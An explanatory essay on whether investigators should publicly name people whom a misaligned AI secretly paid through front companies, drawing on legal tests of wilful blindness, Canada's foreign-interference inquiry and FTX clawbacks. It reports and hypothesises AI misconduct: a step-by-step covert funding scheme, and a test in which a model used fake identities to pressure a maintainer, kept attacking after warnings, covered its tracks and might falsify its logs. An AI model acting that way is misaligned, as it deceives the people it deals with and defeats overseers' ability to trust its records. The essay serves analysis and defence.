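# Whether to name people whom a misaligned AI paid without their knowledge

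## How people could be paid by an AI without knowing it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system may need help from people and could pay for it. If it pays them through a company or an invented investor, they may never learn where the money came from. If an investigation later uncovers the arrangement, whoever publishes the finding (the disclosing body, which could be a government, a court, an inquiry, an AI developer or an online platform) has to decide whether to name the people who took the money.

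Here, a recipient is any person or organisation that received money that originated with the AI. Unwitting recipients did not know the true source, witting recipients did, and semi-witting recipients knew part of it or deliberately avoided finding out.

### Why an AI would pay people

An AI system can pick up unintended goals because nothing in its training selects against them, or because it learns to hide them so that training doesn't remove them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that whatever its goal, such a system would have reason to want fewer restrictions on what it can do. The paper considers an AI that operates inside the company that built it and manipulates that company's employees. Bribery is a form of what the paper calls inducement, which means adding a reward that makes the behaviour the AI wants the rational choice for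 the target.

A secret payment to an outsider differs slightly from a bribe, whose recipient knows they are selling something. The outsider thinks they have found a sponsor, so the payment both induces them to act and deceives them about who is paying.

A misaligned AI might pay people to advocate for it, because as long as people can switch a system off, its prospects depend partly on how many of them would object. Dassanayake and colleagues describe employees whom an AI persuades to argue for it in good faith. With money, the AI can skip the persuasion by finding people who already hold a convenient opinion and funding them to say it more often. It might also buy services that require a body or a legal identity, such as visiting a building or signing a lease. And it might pay to divide its opponents, for instance by funding both the people who want to ban advanced AI and the people who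 want to license it, so that they spend their energy on each other. These motives are inferred from what a misaligned system would find useful, and nobody has observed one acting on them.

### One payment, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a commentator with a large video audience has long argued against a bill that would let regulators shut down AI systems.

The AI first needs money it controls. Andon Labs, a San Francisco research firm, gave an AI agent called Luna a $100,000 budget and a corporate card and told it to open a shop, as Ryan described for RetailWire. A misaligned agent in that position could skim money from the budget. Other misaligned agents might sell freelance work under a false name or steal cryptocurrency.

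Next, the AI would need a front, meaning a company, charity or invented person that hides the true source of the money. The front could be a small media fund with a website and an invented wealthy founder. Much of the setup is filling in online forms, which models can do. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet-service providers and got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. To pass a bank's stricter identity checks, the AI would probably need forged papers or a real person willing to sign as director, who would then be a recipient too.

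The fund writes to the commentator, praises the show and offers $30,000 a month with full editorial freedom. The offer is easy to accept because it requires no change of opinion. The commentator might want to meet the founder on a video call first. When job candidates asked Luna to turn on its camera, it admitted to being an AI, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The operators of a network of dating apps had already solved this problem, according to Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people*. They ran more than 4,700 personas on Claude, a model made by the AI developer Anthropic, and paid gig workers to make the live video calls that the personas could not make convincingly. A human company ran that scheme, but a misaligned AI could also hire people to appear on calls.

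The fund then pays the commentator every month. The commentator declares the money as income and makes more videos, believing everything in them. US prosecutors alleged a similar arrangement in the 2024 Tenet Media case, with employees of a Russian state broadcaster in the AI's place.

These arrangements leave many records, but they are spread very unevenly. The commentator has a contract, emails, invoices, bank statements and a tax return, all of which show the fund's name. The company registry and the bank have files on the fund's supposed director. If the AI hires through an online marketplace, the marketplace has records too. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* describes one that holds the client's money in escrow, adds an 18% fee to the bill and lets the worker withdraw the pay through the payment processor Stripe.

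The AI itself appears only in transcripts, the stored text of what a model read, wrote and did. Developers can search these in bulk. After several incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic filtered its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The search found the four incidents already on record and nothing else as serious. An AI that had copied itself to rented servers would leave no such transcripts with its developer, so investigators would have to infer its involvement from the money and the front's behavior.

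So everything the commentator can check points to a private investor, while the evidence of the AI's involvement is in logs that a company or a government controls. If the commentator shows the contract and insists that a media fund paid for the show, that claim matches their own records.

### The options between naming and shielding

Naming a recipient means publishing their identity in the official account, while shielding them means publishing what happened without identifying them. There are several options between publishing a complete entry and publishing nothing, and the example of the invented commentator shows how they differ.

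If the disclosing body gives the full name, readers learn that this particular host took $360,000 over a year. It could instead give only the role, such as "a political commentator with a large online audience", or use a pseudonym, such as "Commentator A". Readers learn more from a pseudonym than from a role alone because they can follow one person through the whole account and see, for example, that A took money from two fronts and carried on after a colleague raised doubts. The same detail makes re-identification easier, because readers can use it to work out who A is.

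A total such as "The AI paid 40 people about $3 million" reveals less, because it gives the scale of the payments without describing any recipient. Last, the body may tell recipients privately about the finding before publication and leave them out of the published account. If a full document already exists, the body usually redacts it, removing words before publication, as the US Justice Department did with the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

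A disclosing body can combine these options, though it cannot make a name private again after publishing it. It can notify people privately before publishing their names, or start with pseudonyms and add names as the evidence improves.

AISI faced a small version of this choice after its July test, in which a model tried to trick the maintainer of a real open-source software project. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies the maintainer only by role and does not name the project. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify the users the model had contacted and remove what it had left behind. The removal presumably also made re-identification harder. This was an easy case because the maintainer had refused the malicious code and taken no money, so naming them would not have helped anyone understand who was responsible.

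### Two aims that can conflict

The choice is harder with the commentator because the disclosing body has two aims. It wants accountability, since the audience has an interest in knowing who paid for what it watched, and other people can ask whether the commentator should have looked harder at the fund. It also wants people in every political camp to believe that the AI did this, since otherwise they are unlikely to support doing anything about it.

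Naming serves accountability fairly directly, but its effect on whether people accept the findings is less certain. A named commentator may try to protect their reputation by publicly rejecting the finding that the money came from the AI. Followers and political allies then have to choose between a commentator they trust and an official report. If enough of them side with the commentator, the AI keeps the advocates it paid for, and those advocates now have a grievance against the investigators.

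However, readers may not accept an account that withholds names, because they may find it hard to check and suspect that the disclosing body is protecting its friends. How often protecting recipients conflicts with getting the account accepted is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between recipients.

### How close present systems are

Some services already let AI agents hire people. The best known is RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. An agent can search the profiles, post a task, choose an applicant and handle the payment. Three days after the launch, one user, who knew the payer was an AI, posted proof of earning $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил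 человеку* reported this as the first documented payment of its kind.

Most of the trade on RentAHuman seems to be between people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a study by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, who examined 779 listings and found 676 labelled "human", 72 labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 labelled "other". The labels can't be verified from public data. Four people who offer their services on the site told El País that no AI had ever given them a task, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Even when an agent does the hiring, it usually works for a company or a developer, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, and under the site's terms that client is responsible for what the agent does.

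The workers can tell very little about who is paying them. In October 2026 someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist had placed the order. Someone else took €9 to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and Pérez Colomé found no explanation of why anybody wanted this. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that the journalist Reece Rogers signed up for a $110 flower delivery that turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup. He also tried for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, which is paid advocacy on a very small scale.

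Luna, the shop agent, comes closer to an AI that pays people who do not realise it. It found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished, blooloop reported. According to Good Morning America, Andon Labs has acknowledged that Luna disclosed its identity when asked directly but "didn't always lead with it", and Il Sole 24 Ore described it doing the same with suppliers. But Luna was doing a job set by Andon Labs, an ordinary company that anyone could phone, and was spending the company's money. The shop's two full-time workers are formally Andon Labs employees, Fortune (2026) noted.

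The July test is better evidence of deception that nobody asked for. AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

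It is debatable whether this counts as misalignment in the full sense. Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task AISI had given it, though by means AISI had not asked for, and AISI could not establish how far the model believed the situation was fictional. Later replays make an innocent explanation harder to defend, because the model kept attacking after testers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. It launched the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. No money changed hands, but a fake reviewer, like a fake investor, makes a request seem to come from somebody independent.

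In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought that models of the time probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. That judgement now seems out of date. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported on a study of romance scams in which bots persuaded 46% of people to install a dubious app, compared with 18% for human scammers.

In separate cases, AI agents have hired people, paid them, opened accounts and kept up false identities. A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a misaligned AI paying people who did not know where the money came from. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successfully disguised payment would look like ordinary sponsorship.

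### Human payers as evidence

There is no AI case to study, so the evidence has to come mostly from covert funding by states and other human actors. The comparison is reasonable because the recipient is human either way. A commentator who learns who was behind the media fund has to answer much the same questions from much the same audience whether it was an intelligence agency or an AI, and the disclosing body has the same means of naming or shielding recipients. But the payer differs in at least three ways that could change the result.

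An AI may have paid several opposing camps. States have done this too, but the public can usually guess which side a state would like to win. If the list of recipients embarrassed every party, none could use it against the others. That might make people more willing to accept the finding, but it might equally give every party a reason to reject it. Cases in which the money went mostly to one side cannot show which would happen.

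The AI may also still be active when the report appears. A foreign government would be too, but the AI may be running on the computers of the organisation investigating it. When a member of the public challenged the code in the July test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI also found that one agent had left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents discovered and used. An AI that behaved this way could falsify the front's records before investigators copied them. It could also approach recipients again through a new front and pay them to deny everything. A private notice might alert it.

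Finally, audiences have had decades to form opinions about a familiar enemy state such as Russia but have hardly any about an AI that acts for itself, so they may suspect the body making the disclosure instead. After earlier incidents, critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of fearmongering, a charge that The Decoder considers harder to make against a government institute. A recipient may also reasonably suspect that a human was behind the payment, because on present evidence, when an AI agent pays someone, a person or company has nearly always told it to. A disclosing body would have to show both that the AI sent the money and that nobody had instructed it to.

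## Establishing what each recipient knew

Once investigators trace a payment to the AI, the disclosing body still has to work out what the recipient knew. An audience will probably forgive a commentator who was deceived by a fake media fund more readily than one who knowingly took money from the AI. Payment records can't distinguish the two, because both would have the same contract and deposits.

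### Knowledge of what?

A front hides several things at once, and a recipient may see through only some of them. The commentator might notice that the fund's founder has no past and suspect a hidden payer, but wrongly conclude that it is a technology company. Canadian criminal law has a similar problem with drug couriers. In *R. v. Williams*, the Yukon judge Cairns (2026) explained that prosecutors must prove the courier knew about, or was wilfully blind to, a controlled drug and not just other contraband. The package in that case held crack cocaine and 27 bottles of vodka, bound for a village that bans alcohol, and suspicion about the vodka alone would not have been enough.

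A recipient can also know that they are dealing with an AI without knowing that the money comes from it. For example, a commentator who discovers that the fund's grants officer is a chatbot will probably still assume that a person owns the fund. "Semi-witting" covers both this commentator, who made an honest mistake, and one who guessed the truth and deliberately didn't ask. Using the term for both without explanation would be unfair to the first.

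### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness is the legal term for deliberately not finding out, and courts define it narrowly. In *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a person is wilfully blind if they suspect something strongly enough to see the need to ask, and deliberately choose not to. They do this, as Cairns put it, because they want to be able to deny the truth. The US Supreme Court set out a similar test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw), under which the person must believe there is a high probability that something is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court held that a person is not wilfully blind if they are only reckless, meaning they merely know of a serious risk, or negligent, meaning they should have known of it but didn't.

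The company in *Global-Tech* copied a rival's deep fryer, using a model made for a foreign market that carried no US patent markings. It hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied anything. The lawyer found no patent, and the court counted the company's silence as evidence against it. A commentator does much the same thing by asking an accountant to look over the fund's contract without mentioning that the founder has refused every call.

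A recipient who strongly suspected the truth and chose not to ask is wilfully blind, whatever the answer would have been. This matters when the payer is an AI, because a well-built front might survive most checks, for instance by producing a convincing forged passport.

Strange circumstances are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. The woman on trial in *R. v. Williams* took a heavily taped storage bin to an airline's cargo office. She said that the bin had appeared on her balcony, and that a taxi she hadn't ordered came for it and the driver gave her cash for the shipping. She told the staff that it contained clothes and things for work. The defence argued that she was naive and somebody had duped her. Cairns found that the evidence did not show she knew about the drugs inside. She contrasted the case with *Aiello*, an older one with much stronger evidence, in which a man admitted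 that he had "figured it had to be some kind of drug" before hiding a package in his trousers. Aiello's own words showed that he was suspicious, whereas the taxi and the cash show only that a reasonable person might have had qualms, which is not enough in Canadian law.

US election law is stricter with recipients. It forbids anyone to "knowingly" accept foreign money for an election. Under eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, recipients act knowingly if they actually know that the source is foreign, if they know facts from which a reasonable person would conclude that it quite possibly is, or if they know facts that would make a reasonable person inquire and they fail to inquire properly. *Foreign National Report To Congress*, from the election regulator (the FEC), calls these standards actual knowledge,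 "reason to know" and wilful blindness. But the last doesn't require the recipient to have suspected anything, so it would cover people whom the Supreme Court would call negligent. If a disclosing body writes "wilfully blind", some readers will think of the court's meaning and others of the regulator's. It would do better to describe the conduct, by saying that the commentator doubted that the founder existed and did not ask.

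The same rule lists facts that should prompt questions, such as a foreign address or a transfer from a foreign bank. It protects recipients who obtain a copy of the donor's valid US passport papers, unless they actually know that the money is foreign. A comparable list for AI payers might include a founder who never appears on live video, or a fund registered a few weeks before its first payment. A passport check would not reliably expose such a front, but it would give the recipient good evidence of having tried.

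### Evidence about one recipient

The best evidence of what the commentator thought is usually what they wrote at the time. A text to a producer that read "I doubt this guy exists, but let's not ask" would show that they were suspicious and chose not to ask. A message from the fund is weaker evidence because it shows only what the commentator could have read. An inbox that contains no doubts is even weaker evidence that they had none, because people often voice doubts aloud.

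Investigators should compare the contract's terms with those of ordinary contracts. Many legitimate donors want privacy, so a clause that forbids the commentator to name the sponsor may look more suspicious than it is. It would be stronger evidence of knowledge if the commentator had asked for a change, such as deleting a promise about the source of the funds or routing the money through a relative's company. Investigators would also want to know what the commentator's checks covered, when they were made and, as in *Global-Tech*, what the commentator told the people who carried them out.

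Pay far above the market rate is often weaker evidence of what a commentator knew than it seems. If similar shows get $5,000 a month from sponsors, then $30,000 suggests that the payer is buying something else. But this counts against the commentator only if they knew the going rate, and they may think the show is worth the money. Rich patrons also overpay for causes they like. High pay is a good reason to look for other evidence, but alone it shows only that the commentator should have wondered about the payment, which at most proves negligence.

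The remaining kind of evidence is what a recipient does after a warning, and US law enforcement has used it on a large scale.

### How the FBI sorts money mules

Fraudsters abroad need people in the United States to receive their victims' money and pass it on. *Money Mules*, a 2021 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, divides these people into three classes. Unwitting mules believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, and may keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Complicit mules know their role, and some advertise their services or recruit others. The FBI's "witting" is close to what Canadian officials call "semi-witting".

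In a 2021 article for the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), officials from the US Justice and Labor Departments described how agencies treat each class of mule. Agencies send a warning letter to a mule who seems unwitting, and sometimes interview them too. They ask the mule to sign the letter, which explains the fraud and the consequences of continuing to help it. If the mule carries on, or seems to have known something from the start, the government can ask a civil court to order them to stop. Prosecution is for mules who know they are helping a fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes a campaign in which agencies served about 2,970 letters and charged just over 20 people in 2024.

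Mules far outnumber the investigators available, according to NAAG, and proving what one of them knew takes a lot of time. A letter can therefore go to someone without anyone establishing what that person knew, so these figures don't mean that 99% of the mules were innocent. IC3 warns that even unwitting mules can face prison or a fine.

A letter also produces evidence. The vast majority of people stop after receiving one, and if someone doesn't, prosecutors may already have what they need to prove intent. It is much easier to show that a person signed a warning in March and moved more money in April than to reconstruct what they believed.

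However, a warning in March is little evidence of what the mule knew in January. IC3 notes that witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, so a label needs a date. Suppose the commentator's bank questioned the fund in June, and the commentator told a friend that the bank was probably right but kept taking the money without asking any questions. A fair account would call the commentator unwitting until June and semi-witting after that.

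Unwitting recipients may be more common among people an AI sponsors than among money mules. Passing strangers' money through a personal account is odd, and banks look out for it. A sponsored commentator only has to make the videos they would have made anyway, which raises fewer suspicions.

### Canada's unnamed politicians

In Canada, a committee published labels of this kind, and a judge then checked them against the secret evidence. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), whose MPs and senators may read classified intelligence, released a redacted report on foreign interference on 3 June 2024. NSICOP (2024) wrote that it had seen "troubling intelligence" about parliamentarians who were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts. Its examples included "knowingly or through willful blindness" taking money from foreign missions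 or their proxies, with the source disguised. It did not name the people in those examples.

The committee did distinguish them from people who knew nothing. In one case, India had probably reimbursed a proxy who gave money to candidates from two parties, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) assessed that none of the candidates knew the money came from India. These candidates are the report's closest match to the commentator.

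The distinction soon blurred. Global News opened its story with politicians who were "knowingly working with hostile countries", and gave the fuller phrase "witting or semi-witting" only further down. Jagmeet Singh, who led the New Democratic Party, read an unredacted version and said it showed that a "number of MPs" had knowingly helped foreign governments, according to Cornwall Seaway News. People spoke of traitors and demanded names. On 11 June the House of Commons voted to refer the matter to the public inquiry into foreign interference that the judge Marie-Josée Hogue was already leading.

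Hogue's staff obtained the raw intelligence behind the documents that NSICOP had relied on, and her inquiry questioned senior officials in private, so she saw more than the committee had. Hogue (2025), in *The Government's Capacity to Detect, Deter and Counter Foreign Interference*, reported that some of the claims went further than the intelligence could support and that others were wrong.

The committee made some errors in describing its sources. It attributed two episodes of helping a foreign state to one MP, but the intelligence on the second episode concerned a different MP. Hogue pointed out that readers are more confident of wrongdoing when they hear of two incidents. The committee also named the wrong country as having compromised an MP, and presented something an outsider had told CSIS as CSIS's own assessment. It described an official whom one parliamentarian had dealt with as an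 undeclared intelligence officer, meaning a spy. The official was a declared officer, whose posting Canada knew about, and the parliamentarian probably knew this too.

Other errors were already in the intelligence. CSIS had reported to a minister that an elected official gave India confidential information, but the government had made that information public before the official allegedly passed it on. CSIS eventually agreed that it had no indication that the official had shared anything confidential. In a separate case, NSICOP wrote that an MP had given confidential information to a foreign intelligence officer, and in the classified version of its report it also called the information "privileged". The information was unclassified and not legally privileged, though CSIS still considered the MP's choice to share it a red flag.

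The mistakes about wittingness are the most relevant to an AI's recipients. The committee described "a textbook example of foreign interference" in which a foreign state supported "a witting politician". Hogue found that the briefing the committee cited did not contain the textbook phrase, and that the document that did contain it did not call the politician witting. CSIS told her that the politician knew of the foreign state's help and had accepted it, but CSIS had not concluded that the politician was knowingly taking part in foreign interference. In most of the cases, CSIS had not assessed wittingness, and the committee had drawn the conclusion itself.

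Hogue saw no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament, but thought some members might have shown poor judgement or questionable ethics. She also thought some might have knowingly accepted support from foreign officials or their proxies without necessarily realizing it was interference. She acknowledged that the committee's members were judging colleagues they believed had crossed a line, while she looked only at what the intelligence revealed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether she or the committee read the intelligence better, because secrecy forced her to describe the cases almost as abstractly as the committee had.

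### Why the payer's records show little about the recipient

CSIS hadn't assessed what the politicians knew because it was investigating foreign states and came across the politicians incidentally. Hogue gives the example of police investigating a criminal organisation. Their wiretaps and informants may show that its members think a certain public official is corruptible. The police then learn what the organisation wants to do but very little about the official, since the criminals could be mistaken.

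An AI's records also can't establish what a recipient knew. If its notes describe the commentator as "cooperative", that is evidence of what the AI believed, and perhaps of how it chose whom to pay. But the AI may have used the word for everyone who answered emails promptly, so investigators have to investigate the commentator directly to learn what the commentator knew.

### Why Hogue named nobody

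Many people wanted the inquiry to publish the names. Hogue refused, partly because her job was to assess how well the government counters interference, not to judge individuals. The law on inquiries would also have required her to notify anyone she criticised of the allegation and give them a full opportunity to answer it, which she could not do with classified evidence. Even the fact that NSICOP had referred to a particular MP was secret, and disclosing it could have put sources at risk or been a crime. The classified report did not name the politicians either, so the inquiry and CSIS both had to use its footnotes to work out whom it meant.

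Only some of these reasons apply to an AI's payments. Much of the evidence would be bank records and transcripts, which a disclosing body could often show to the commentator without endangering an informant. Hogue thought that inquiries which don't have to rely on intelligence can better reach conclusions about individuals, because they can offer a fairer process. But if the AI's developer kept the transcripts secret, the commentator would be in the same position as the Canadian MPs, and a public accusation would be unfair for the same reason.

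Because the committee left out the names, its accusation cast suspicion on all MPs, and especially, in Hogue's view, on those from diverse backgrounds. Jenny Kwan, an MP and alleged victim of foreign interference, told the inquiry that protesters had confronted her on her way to a committee hearing and called parliamentarians, including her, traitors. A finding that "some commentators on AI policy" knowingly took an AI's money could similarly cast suspicion on everyone in a much smaller group. The strong wording probably caused much of the harm in Canada. A report that some MPs had accepted help without asking enough questions would have been less likely to start a hunt for traitors.

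### Matching the label to the evidence

The Canadian case supports the rule that a published label must not go beyond the evidence for it. How much evidence is enough depends on what will happen to the recipient. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, in a circumstantial case, must find that guilt is the only reasonable inference. A US agency can send a warning letter on much less evidence. Hogue thought a prime minister could properly rely on untested intelligence when choosing a cabinet, because nobody has a right to be a minister, but that publicly calling an MP a traitor on the same basis would be entirely unfair.

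Publicly calling someone witting can end their career without a trial. A disclosing body that isn't a court may be unable to meet the criminal standard of proof, but it should at least have something the recipient wrote or did that is hard to explain unless they knew, and it should have heard their answer. To call someone "semi-witting", it should have evidence that they knew part of the truth or actually had suspicions. If the evidence shows only that they should have been suspicious, the body can say only that they missed warning signs.

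Calling a recipient "unwitting" is also a claim about what they knew. CSIS had assessed that the candidates who received Indian money did not know its source. If nobody has looked into what the commentator knew, the accurate wording is that investigators did not establish it. This will disappoint a commentator who wants to be cleared, but it is safer than calling them "unwitting" and having to withdraw the word if a message later suggests they knew.

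Whoever writes the label should also read the original messages. Hogue followed claims from operational reports through intelligence assessments to the public version, and found that summarising could remove detail and precision. An investigation of an AI might involve millions of transcripts summarised by another AI model, which could easily change "did not object" to "agreed".

### When the AI's own records are the evidence

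An AI could leave more complete evidence than a foreign state does. Hogue compared intelligence to a mosaic of partial conversations and separate reports. But a developer's transcripts might contain every message the AI sent to the commentator. Investigators could then read the whole exchange and see whether the AI ever revealed what it was.

But the records may be false. Hogue warns that human sources can have motives to fabricate, or to tell an intelligence agency what they think it wants to hear. A misaligned AI that expected investigators to read its notes could also have motives to lie, and an agent in the UK institute's July test did cover its tracks. The AI might write that its favourite advocates knew nothing, to protect them. It might also invent payments to its critics, or record that they knew everything, so that investigators would ruin them. A body that copied such notes into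 its report would let the AI decide whom to accuse.

Suppose the AI's log contains the line "The host knows what we are and is happy to continue." By itself, this shows only that the AI wrote it. Bank statements may confirm that the host received $360,000, but they don't show what the host knew. The body could print the line with a warning that nothing else supports it, but given what happened to "semi-witting" in Canada, it should expect headlines to omit the warning.

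Suppose the transcript shows that the AI told the host on 4 May that no human was behind the fund. Investigators should look for the same message in the host's inbox or at the email provider, where the AI could less easily have altered it. If it is there, the host had a chance to know from 4 May, though they may not have read it or taken it seriously. If the host wrote back "I don't want to know, just keep paying", the evidence supports "semi-witting" from that date. If the host instead asked the AI to keep its name off the invoices so that viewers wouldn't find out, "witting" would be fair. If no copy of the message exists outside the AI's own logs, the body should report the payments and state that it could not establish what the host knew.

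## What publishing the names achieves

Accountability involves more than blame, and parts of it apply to people who did nothing wrong. Those parts apply to the commentator even if investigators find that the commentator was deceived and never suspected anything.

### Duties that need no fault

Blame depends on what a person knew or should have known, but some duties depend only on what happened. In many countries, someone who buys a bicycle in good faith and later learns it was stolen isn't blamed for the theft but has to return the bicycle, because it still belongs to the original owner.

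A duty to repay the AI's money would work in a similar way, provided the money has an owner. A company whose budget the AI skimmed has a good claim to it. If the AI earned the money by freelancing under a false name, its clients got the work they paid for, and it isn't clear whom the commentator should repay. The commentator also made videos in return and has probably spent most of the $360,000 on staff and equipment. Demanding all of it back could bankrupt them for believing a lie that might have fooled anyone. It seems fairer to ask them to return whatever is left and refuse further payments.

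The commentator has a duty to correct the record once they learn the truth. For a year they told viewers that an independent fund paid for the show, and they weren't lying, because they believed it. But if they leave the statement up after learning that it is false, they themselves are deceiving viewers. A recipient who was innocent while being paid can therefore become blameworthy later.

The commentator may also owe people an account of what checks they made. People expect a driver who hits a pedestrian to stop and explain what happened, even if the driver could not have avoided it, because the driver was there. Likewise, the commentator knows better than anyone whether they ever asked to meet the fund's founder. The answer helps others decide whether the commentator deserves any blame, and may help the next person who gets a similar offer.

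The commentator could repay the money in private, but a correction has to reach the viewers, who will then know who took the money. So a recipient who does everything they should will be publicly identified anyway, though they will have told the story themselves. Official naming matters most when a recipient refuses to make a public correction.

### Whether publicity punishes the innocent

If a report on a misaligned AI names the commentator, they could lose sponsors and friends, and their name would turn up in searches for decades. To the commentator this would be a punishment, though they have committed no offence. A court hears defendants before punishing them and tries to match the penalty to the offence, but publicity has no such limits. Even if the report explains that the commentator knew nothing, many people will see only a headline about a host on an AI's payroll.

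A defender of naming can reply that publication is a warning. When a company recalls baby formula, the notice gives the brand even if a supplier caused the contamination, because parents can't act on a warning about "a brand of formula". The harm to the company is a side effect. Similarly, viewers can't reconsider what they heard from someone identified only as "a political commentator with a large online audience". If the AI funded a candidate's campaign, voters have a comparable claim to be told. The candidate may be innocent, but the AI presumably expected to gain from their election, and voters may want to take that into account.

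This reply is convincing for people who ask the public for its trust or its votes. It is much weaker for a painter or courier whom the AI hired, since nobody relied on their opinions. It also justifies only as much publicity as is needed to warn the public. The disclosing body can publish the payments, the dates and the finding that the commentator did not know the AI was paying them, without speculating about their character. The commentator suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended a punishment, so the reply works only if the public benefits enough to justify that harm.

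### What an audience can reassess

The commentator opposed the shutdown bill before the money came, and an AI paying to broadcast their arguments doesn't make those arguments any weaker. But viewers can reconsider how much to infer from the arguments' prominence. If the show doubled its coverage of the bill once the payments began, viewers who thought the bill was suddenly a major issue were partly responding to coverage the AI had paid for. They can also check whether the show stopped inviting people who disagreed.

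A viewer may follow three commentators who all oppose the bill and count them as three independent judgements. If the AI chose all three because they already opposed it, and paid them to keep saying so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed. If only a total is published, such as 40 people and $3 million, the viewer learns that some of the agreement they hear was amplified, but can't tell whether their three commentators were among the 40. They may end up distrusting everyone, or everyone except the people they like. Names would let them reassess only the commentators who were paid, though loyal viewers may well not reassess anyone.

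### Recovering the money

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a long effort began to recover money from people who may have had no idea where it came from. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years in prison for fraud and other crimes. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner to review the investigations into the company. According to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), investigators had found more than 1,000 political contributions, totalling over $200 million, to politicians and groups in both major US parties. Supposed loans to FTX insiders, which were really transfers of customers' or company funds, paid for many of them. Prosecutors also alleged that two executives had acted as straw donors, who give someone else's money in their own names. A campaign that received one of their donations would have known which executive gave it, but presumably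 not that the money belonged to FTX's customers.

The managers who took over the bankrupt company FTX publicly invited recipients to return the money in December 2022. They then sent private letters, announced on 5 February 2023 in FTX's *Confidential Letters Follow Public Request on December 19, 2022* (2023). They asked for the money by 28 February and reserved the right to sue for it, with interest. In the announcement, they did not accuse recipients of any fault, but they warned that giving the same amount to charity would not cancel the claim. Such a gift might improve a politician's reputation, but it would not return the money to FTX's customers. The managers were then seeking about $93 million, as Schwartz (2023) reported in *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M*.

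Cleary found that many recipients had returned the money to FTX or handed it to the Justice Department by May 2024. Others took much longer. The Defiant's *FTX Debtors Retrieve $14.5M of Political Donations* reports $14.5 million in settlements in November 2024, including $6 million from House Majority PAC and $3 million from Senate Majority PAC, two groups that fund Democratic candidates for Congress. Some of that seems to have been promised but not yet paid. NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins’ Tainted Contributions* (2026) reports that Senate Majority PAC had handed over only $2 million by December 2025. Women Vote, which received $2.25 million from one executive, paid $650,000 in April 2026 and still owed another $650,000.

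FTX also sued six political groups, most aligned with Republicans, for roughly $28.75 million (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). It agreed to drop the suits in July 2025 on unpublished terms. NOTUS found that two of the groups paid $825,000 and $1.05 million that summer. Because so many of the agreements are private, it is unclear how much of the $200 million came back.

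This is weaker evidence for naming than it may seem. The letters were confidential, but many of the recipients were already on public record because US campaigns have to report their donors. Investigators matched FTX's internal documents against those filings. Publicity may explain why politicians promised refunds so quickly after the collapse, but collecting the money took years of negotiation and litigation. The case doesn't show whether FTX would have recovered less from recipients whose names were secret.

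The invented commentator's sponsorship would not appear in a campaign filing, so a letter to them could be private. The owner of the money would need the commentator's name to write to them or sue them, but the disclosing body could give the owner the name without publishing it. Recovering small payments is hardly a reason to identify anyone. FTX's lawyers concluded that the smallest charitable gifts were not worth pursuing because doing so would cost more than it recovered.

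### Letting outsiders check the finding

If the report names the commentator, journalists can ask to see the contract and compare the payment dates with the videos. A former producer may come forward with emails. If the investigators have made a mistake, somebody can prove it with the commentator's bank statements, which would show no payments from the fund. Naming only the front would allow some of these checks, since reporters could look up its registration and other recipients might recognise it. But readers would still have to trust the disclosing body about who took the money and what they did afterwards.

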